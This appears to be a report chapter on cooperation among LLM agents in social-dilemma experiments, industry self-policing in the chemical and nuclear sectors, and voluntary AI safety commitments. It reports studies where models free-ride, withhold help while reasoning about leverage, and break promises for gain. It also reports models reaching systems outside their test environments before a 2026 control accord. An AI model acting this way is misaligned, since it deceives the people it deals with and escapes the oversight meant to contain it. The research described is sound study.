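Two influential experiments from 2024 used other games. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit, so from a full lake each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and can talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends.

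Most models emptied the lake almost at once. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 53% of runs across the three settings, and eight of the 13 models in the main results never lasted that long. Overfishing mostly failed as free-riding, because a group that empties the lake in the first month gets 20 tons per agent, while restraint would have brought 120 over the year. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures largely to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches.

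Agents did much better with a prompt meant to make them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the added sentence, which tells the agent that stocks will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable limit, so the agent no longer has to do the hardest calculation. The improvement may come more from this than from any moral reasoning.

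Later models handle the basic problem better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which tested GPT-5 among others, ordinary agents never overused the resource when all agents had equal power. When one agent had power over the rest, subordinate agents running on GPT-5 or GPT-4o first overused it in the twelfth and last round, while those running on o4-mini did so in the first or second. A patient but selfish player would also take more only at the end.

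*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether agents could develop cooperation over ten generations. In each generation, 12 agents played 12 rounds in pairs, and no two agents met more than once. In each pair, a donor could give up some of its units, and the recipient received twice as many. The donor could see what the recipient had last given, and what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, up to three steps back. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

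Donations rose over the generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and hardly changed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. But cooperation took off only in the three Claude runs that began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and failed in the two that began at 44% and 47%. Five runs can't establish a threshold, but the pattern fits an assurance game, in which early doubts about whether others will donate keep everyone's donations low.

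When donors could also spend resources to punish, Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer on average, though they punished only about once in 1,700 encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have been enough, as it sometimes is among people, but the Claude runs varied so much that the gain could also be due to chance.

### Current models

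The most systematic comparison of newer models is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each model played ten rounds against other models and against fixed strategies such as always defecting. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, and labelled the two moves with arbitrary letters.

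| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus and Sonnet (four models) | 69–72% |
| Claude Haiku (two models) | 39–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

Affonso puts average human cooperation in one-off games at about 37%, in the middle of this range. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The 33-fold fall in cooperation that he describes across generations of OpenAI's models compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Nano, a very small model. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperates nearly as much as GPT-4o mini. The safer conclusion is that replacing one model with another from the same company can change how an agent cooperates, without ordinary capability tests showing the change.

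Models with similar average cooperation rates behaved differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Affonso suggests that for Claude cooperation may be an end in itself, but he accepts that the model may not apply the argument for defecting in the last round to its own choice.

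These results bear on whether reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended thinking and found hardly any difference, with rates of 26.5% and 28.5% respectively. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared older, non-reasoning models with Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. Unlike the older models, they also cooperated every time in a control game where cooperating was always the most profitable move. This suggests that reasoning helps a model identify the most profitable choice, which is often to cooperate in a repeated game with a partner who reciprocates.

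*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) complicates this account. It placed agents in tasks where they lost nothing by helping each other, and some capable models still withheld help. In their private notes, these models wrote about leverage and bargaining, as if they were in a market. Taken together, the evidence fits the claim in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, but not the stronger claim that reasoning turns models into free-riders.

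In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperative models respond to incentives at all. Six players each start with 40 units and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group gives 120 units in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. Players who split the target equally give 20 units and keep 20, while if nobody gives, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so meeting the target is better for the group only when *p* is above one half.

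The experiment used five models that companies might plausibly use for large numbers of agents: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of them gave about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose money. Several models could correctly identify which strategy paid more at each risk level, but hardly changed what they gave. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from giving little at low risk to giving an equal share at high risk, and only when the prompt told it to care about its own payoff alone.

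Identical agents that each give their share look as successful as agents that have worked out that cooperation benefits them, but only the second group would change their behaviour if the stakes or the partners changed. Most models in these studies are also smaller or older than the strongest available in late 2026, so the cooperation rates may soon be out of date.

### Groups with a defector, and groups with people

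Huynh and colleagues also grouped each model with five scripted players who never gave anything. One player with 40 units can't reach the target of 120, so every contribution was wasted, yet no model consistently gave nothing. This makes such agents easy to exploit, because within any one game, whoever gives less ends with more, whether or not the group succeeds.

Mixing models brought a different weakness. A shortfall in the last round often caused groups to fail if their members had given only their exact share, though groups that had given more than they needed to could absorb it. Suppose all six players give their exact share until the last round, when one gives nothing. The pot stops at 118. With *p* at 0.9, that player's expected payoff falls from 20 to 2.2 and everyone else's from 20 to 2.

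One selfish member also damages the group in shared-resource games. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit to groups of GPT-4o agents, and the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) gave agents deliberate, multi-step strategies for undermining the group. Groups that kept to agreed limits lasted all 12 rounds, but those with uncooperative agents collapsed within one to seven rounds. This suggests that planned defection is considerably harder to contain than plain greed, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

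People seem less sensitive to a single defecting machine, at least when they can't identify it. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested groups of three people and one bot in a public goods game. The bot always contributed, matched the others or free-rode. In every version, average contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens to about 30–40 over ten rounds, with only small differences between bots. Telling people that the fourth player was an AI lowered contributions by a few tokens. Players saw only group totals, so they couldn't tell who was free-riding, and the result may not hold where people can see who gave what.

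Talking increases cooperation with language models, as it does among people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%, as high as with a human partner under comparable conditions. People tended to reciprocate when playing with a human. With the model, they tended to cooperate unconditionally and carried out only about half of their threats to punish. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so they lost little by trusting it, but a less cooperative agent could have exploited that trust.

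Agents that always cooperate may not get the best response from people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 participants, compared agents with selfish, cooperative and fair personas. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from participants as humans did, although these agents sometimes broke their promises.

### What changes with the prompt

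Models often recognise the game. One agent in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) received rules that did not name the game, and replied that this was a classic scenario "often called a 'Public Goods Game.'" A model that recognises the game could give the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing, or copy how people behaved in published experiments. In both cases, its choice would be weak evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

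The main prompt in *Corrupted by Reasoning* named the game. As a check, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote it as a story about a community project. Llama behaved the same, but o1-mini held back in 46% of its decisions instead of 69%. The new wording also encouraged cooperation by inviting agents to think of the community's success, and each model played this version only once. When they changed the payoffs instead, again with one run each, o1-mini's rate ranged from 51% to 91%. The gap between the two models persisted in all of these tests, though o1-mini's exact rate varied.

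Showing the payoffs as numbers has a clearer effect. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put 14 models in realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the numbers made self-interested equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that were best for the group 10.6 points less common. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story, models defected about 91% of the time on average. Most of Affonso's models defected far less, even though his prompts were also abstract. His games had ten rounds and a visible history, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

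*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma fixed and changed only the presentation. Moral wording, wording about risk, and presenting the game's history as a story instead of a table could all shift cooperation. A model's cooperation rate therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. Comparing models on the same prompt is safer. A different prompt could still reorder models with similar rates, but gaps as wide as those in Affonso's table are unlikely to come from wording alone.

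Agents' behaviour also depends on the goal they are given. In Huynh and colleagues' game, agents still contributed at zero risk when the wording was neutral, but most models contributed less when told that only their own final payoff mattered. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises for their own gain, but the models were prompted to maximise their final payout, so they may just have been following instructions. Such instructions do not always produce selfish play. Vallinder and Hughes also told their agents to maximise their own units, and Claude's donations still rose.

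Telling a model to get the best deal is a flaw in an experiment meant to show what the model does by default. It is less of a flaw in one meant to predict how agents will behave at work, because a company that sends an agent to negotiate will probably give it the same instruction. Games with that instruction may then be the better guide, provided that play in games carries over to real tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that it does for teams of models doing scientific work. The agents in those teams share a goal, so the finding may not apply to agents working for rival companies.

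The agents are also doubtful substitutes for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine models with human players in a large networked prisoner's dilemma. In the model chosen for closer study, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, but the agents differed from each other less than people do and responded differently to their neighbours' choices. A simulated group can therefore match the human average without showing why people cooperate or stop cooperating.

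## Self-policing in the chemical and nuclear power industries

The American nuclear power industry began policing its own safety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American chemical industry did the same after the Bhopal disaster in 1984. The disasters had convinced companies that they would suffer for each other's mistakes. People who have studied the nuclear program generally think well of it. The chemical program did little or nothing to reduce its members' pollution, though it may have prevented some accidents.

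### One firm's accident, every firm's problem

If outsiders can't tell a careful company from a careless one, an accident at either hurts the reputation of both. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) calls this a reputation commons. A company that spends money on safety protects its competitors' reputations as well as its own, so each company has a reason to leave the spending to others.

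Barnett and King looked for this effect in share prices. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and tracked the shares of firms with chemical operations for five days after each. The company responsible lost about 1% of its expected value on average. Other companies lost value too, and these losses grew after Bhopal.

### Responsible Care

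On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

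The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association risked losing members, because companies can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining. Jennifer Nash observes that associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

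Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise but set no targets for pollution or safety. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

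Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. Members that made slow progress received offers of help and some peer pressure, which a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

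Some members did not meet the requirement to be open about their policies. In 1992, campaigners phoned 192 participating plants with nine questions, and only about 19 plants answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

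### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox had an unusual advantage because US law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions. They used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions *E*\* from its number of employees *s*, separately for each year and line of business, and compared the prediction with the plant's actual emissions *E*:

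$$\text{relative emissions} = E - E^*, \qquad E^* = \alpha + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 s^2$$

A positive result meant that a plant polluted more than others of its size and type. A firm's score was the average of its plants' results, weighted by plant size, and the firm improved when its score fell from one year to the next.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as Olson's theory predicts, since they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. But members also tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. The study therefore provides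 no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the same years. Improvement sped up among non-members after 1989, while members continued at about their old rate, so looking only at members' emissions before and after that year could have given Responsible Care undue credit. One possible reason is that Responsible Care turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

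A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution were more likely to join, membership would look harmful even if it did nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled this partly by using information about a company's other plants. In an earlier draft, they give the example of a Dow plant in New Jersey, where local pressure might lead Dow to join. Dow's Louisiana plant would then also become a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

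Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference is equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. The draft, which used fewer plants and focused on pollution per employee, mostly found no difference. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found the average reduction that members had promised.

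The same two economists got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010, so any benefit may have been confined to the early years.

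If the early benefit was real, private incentives could plausibly explain the contrast. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its own workers and lowers its own share price. In the terms of the token game, accident prevention may return more than one token to the company that pays for it, while much of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people. Companies need advice to prevent accidents well, but they need some form of pressure to cut air pollution.

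Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation without cutting pollution. Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to other companies' share prices after the programme began, and that accidents at member firms did less harm to the rest of the industry. Members had held thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation, whereas overfishing hurts fishers directly. The association could therefore help its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

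### Adding an outside check

The association approved independent certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Comparing members with non-members before and after the change should show whether the lack of inspection had been the main weakness.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically detectable average effect on emissions. An earlier version of a study by Li and colleagues found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), the published version, reports the same result. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect,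 but the certifiers were checking management practices, and a company can have all the right procedures without reducing its emissions.

King is more positive about how the programme developed. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report's statement that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later evaluations don't support this for emissions or accidents. It is easier to defend his broader conclusion that successful programmes combine impartial checks with some outside power to punish, such as the threat of government regulation.

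### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the owners of other nuclear plants fear for the whole industry. Taylor and Wolak (2012) argue in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that, because other fuels can produce electricity, the public could respond to an accident at one plant by closing them all. One industry leader said that every licensee was a hostage of every other. Joseph Rees drew on the remark for the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of how the industry changed.

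In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. By 2010 it had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, roughly one every two years at each plant. The inspectors, who include staff from other nuclear companies, assess how well people know their jobs, the condition of equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management. INPO then presents the findings to the company's chief executive in front of the company's managers.

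At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees found that the reports were very restrained, because chief executives were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO then began to give each report only to the plant's owner. According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO, this made discussion of problems more open.

The companies still learned how their peers had done, but they saw only the ratings. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a closed meeting and showed them each company's rating by name, from 1 (the best) to 5. Those with the best ratings received praise and a plaque, while those with the worst had to sit through a discussion of their problems. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives are "really challenged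 by their peers".

Embarrassment did not always work. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO found that managers were not enforcing standards, and it found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but another review found many faults. INPO then set up an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and safety and reliability improved. The penalties became more severe as the company continued to resist, much as in the communities Ostrom studied.

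A plant's grade affected what it paid for insurance. Ellis lists insurance rates and pressure from the industry among the things that made companies accountable. Jack Devanney, a blogger who champions INPO, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, in effect made plants insure each other. He also argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. If he is right, a company could not save money by staying out, even though membership was voluntary.

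INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Only the commission could order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Critics thought the commission was a rather weak regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accused it of yielding to the industry in the 1980s, and quoted an official who complained in 1987 that it "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". Some commentators cited by Taylor and Wolak also thought that the commission left much of its work to INPO. The threat of a shutdown may still have frightened companies, but a regulator that relies on the industry's own inspectors is a weaker check on them.

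After 1979, the rate of unplanned shutdowns fell, most of all at plants that had been at highest risk before the accident. Nuclear plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. But output measures reliability more than safety, and it had begun to rise before INPO existed. Taylor and Wolak also credit tighter regulation, company mergers and pricing rules that rewarded output. Because every plant came under INPO, researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, as they can in the chemical industry.

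### Too many differences for two cases

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 1,500, with roughly one in ten in Responsible Care | 101 utilities with a stake in a plant in 1991, all plants under INPO |
| Competition | Firms competed for customers | Regulation limited competition, especially before the 1990s |
| Inspection | Self-assessment at first, certification from 2005 | Visits by INPO teams from the start |
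| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Poor grades before peers, pressure to replace managers, dearer insurance |
| Regulator | No government enforcement of the codes | A regulator that could close plants and sometimes saw INPO's findings |

All five differences favoured nuclear power, so any of them could explain why its self-policing seems to have worked better. They may also depend on each other, since an industry needs inspections to know whom to penalise. Separating their effects would require other cases, such as an industry with strict inspections and fierce competition. The chemical industry's move to certification comes closest, because it changed the inspections and left most of the other factors the same. It suggests that checking procedures is not enough by itself, but it provides little evidence about INPO's more thorough visits.

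The larger difference between the two industries was that most chemical firms could stay outside the association and still benefit if the industry's reputation improved. The number of firms may matter less, since the association had 180 members, not vastly more than the 101 utilities.

Taylor and Wolak worried about competition even in the nuclear industry. As electricity markets opened up, more plants could sell at prices that changed by the hour. A plant with running costs of about $15 per megawatt-hour might normally sell at $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. After running costs, an hour at that price earns about as much as three ordinary days, which gives an owner a strong reason to postpone a safety shutdown.

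Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster involving one company's model could bring restrictions on them all. But they compete for customers, staff and investors much more intensely than the regulated utilities of 1979 did, and a rival could use a company's poor grade against it. Their safety pledges, like Responsible Care, began as voluntary promises, and no US agency licenses their models as the nuclear regulator licenses reactors.

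It is also unclear whether one AI developer's accident would hurt all the others. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have less reason than nuclear companies to police each other, because people consider finance essential and will not close the whole industry after one bank fails. If governments come to see AI the same way, developers will have less to fear from a competitor's accident and less reason to fund a body like INPO.

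## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed three sets of voluntary safety commitments, two with the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul. None includes a penalty for breaking it. Several companies have also published their own safety policies, and some of these let a company relax its precautions if its rivals don't take similar ones.

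### What the companies promised

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 in July 2023, 8 more in September, Apple in July 2024 | 16 at the summit | 6 |
| Main duties | Test models, share information, protect them from theft, report publicly | Publish a safety framework and keep severe risks below set thresholds | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
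| Timing | At once, until regulation replaces them | Framework due by the next summit, in France | First deadlines at the end of 2026 |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who obtains them run the model. In addition, they agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, and research social risks.

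Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released, a narrower scope than the list suggests. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed it and had very few obligations. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

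The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain the strongest promise of the three. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

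President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several of the companies disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

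The accord had no deadlines until the signatories met officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. An auditor could start work a month before the standards are agreed. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

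On paper, this is still more demanding than the chemical industry's certification, because the accord's auditors have to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the right procedures exist. The importance of that difference will depend on how much each company lets its auditor see.

### Who kept the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues scored how well 16 companies had kept the eight 2023 commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. One indicator, for example, was whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence from documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. They settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Vague wording caused much of the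 disagreement, so companies may also have understood the same promise differently in good faith.

| First signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average was about 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. This fits Olson's expectation that the members of a group with the most at stake contribute the most, although Forum membership also helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

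Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. (The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores listed there fit the lower figure.) They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. This is surprising because such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

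By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, including the eight that don't make models that produce either. Companies that largely don't develop their own models were not given points in the same way for the security of model weights. This inconsistency makes the ranking of the commitments less reliable than it looks.

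Still, free-riding theory roughly predicts the contrast between advertising a model's abilities and guarding its weights. A company gets most of the benefit from describing its product well, but if someone steals a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on other people.

A company might protect its weights well and still say little about how, because describing security measures in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had given public evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did.

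The scores are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how safely they behave. Public reporting was only one of the eight commitments, but a company could keep the other seven in private and still get a low score. It could also gain points for publishing a statement that it didn't follow. When a company's conduct was mixed, the scorers gave it credit for the helpful part. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

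Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so their scores also cannot show whether signing made any difference. OpenAI might have done 25 of the 30 things without signing. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it too found little evidence of how well such measures work in practice, let alone over the long term.

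Outsiders can occasionally see a breach. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. This was detected in under six months because the institute knew whether it had received access. No outsider has such direct knowledge of whether a company is keeping a promise to guard its own model weights.

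*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gave to seven developers in summer 2025. None got more than a D for its preparations to keep far more capable systems under control. The institute judged the companies' plans against its own standard, so a company could get an F without breaking a promise.

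### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic hoped to start what it called a race to the top, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

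Some of the later frameworks make restraint depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's less specific *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

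Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' position creates a duty for Anthropic.

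| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such a case | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
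| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In a close race with at least one careless competitor, none of the three rows requires a delay. The same is true when Anthropic can't tell whether a competitor is careful, because the second row requires strong evidence that competitors are careful. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

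Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Tests could no longer settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. The safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Here it cited RAND, a research institute, which judged that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

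Anthropic was blunter with journalists. Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic objected that Anthropic had presented its earlier policy as unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, the critic argued, it could have said so from the start. The critic called the change to a conditional policy "massive". The objection seems right about the text, since a reader of the original policy would not have guessed that the pledge depended on competition. Other people may have relied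 on the pledge when they decided how far to trust the company.

In April, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification to its version history that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. A pledge is useful to rivals because it helps them predict what a company will do when pausing is expensive. The clarification does not help them do this, since every company is already free to pause.

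### Conditional cooperation or a shared excuse

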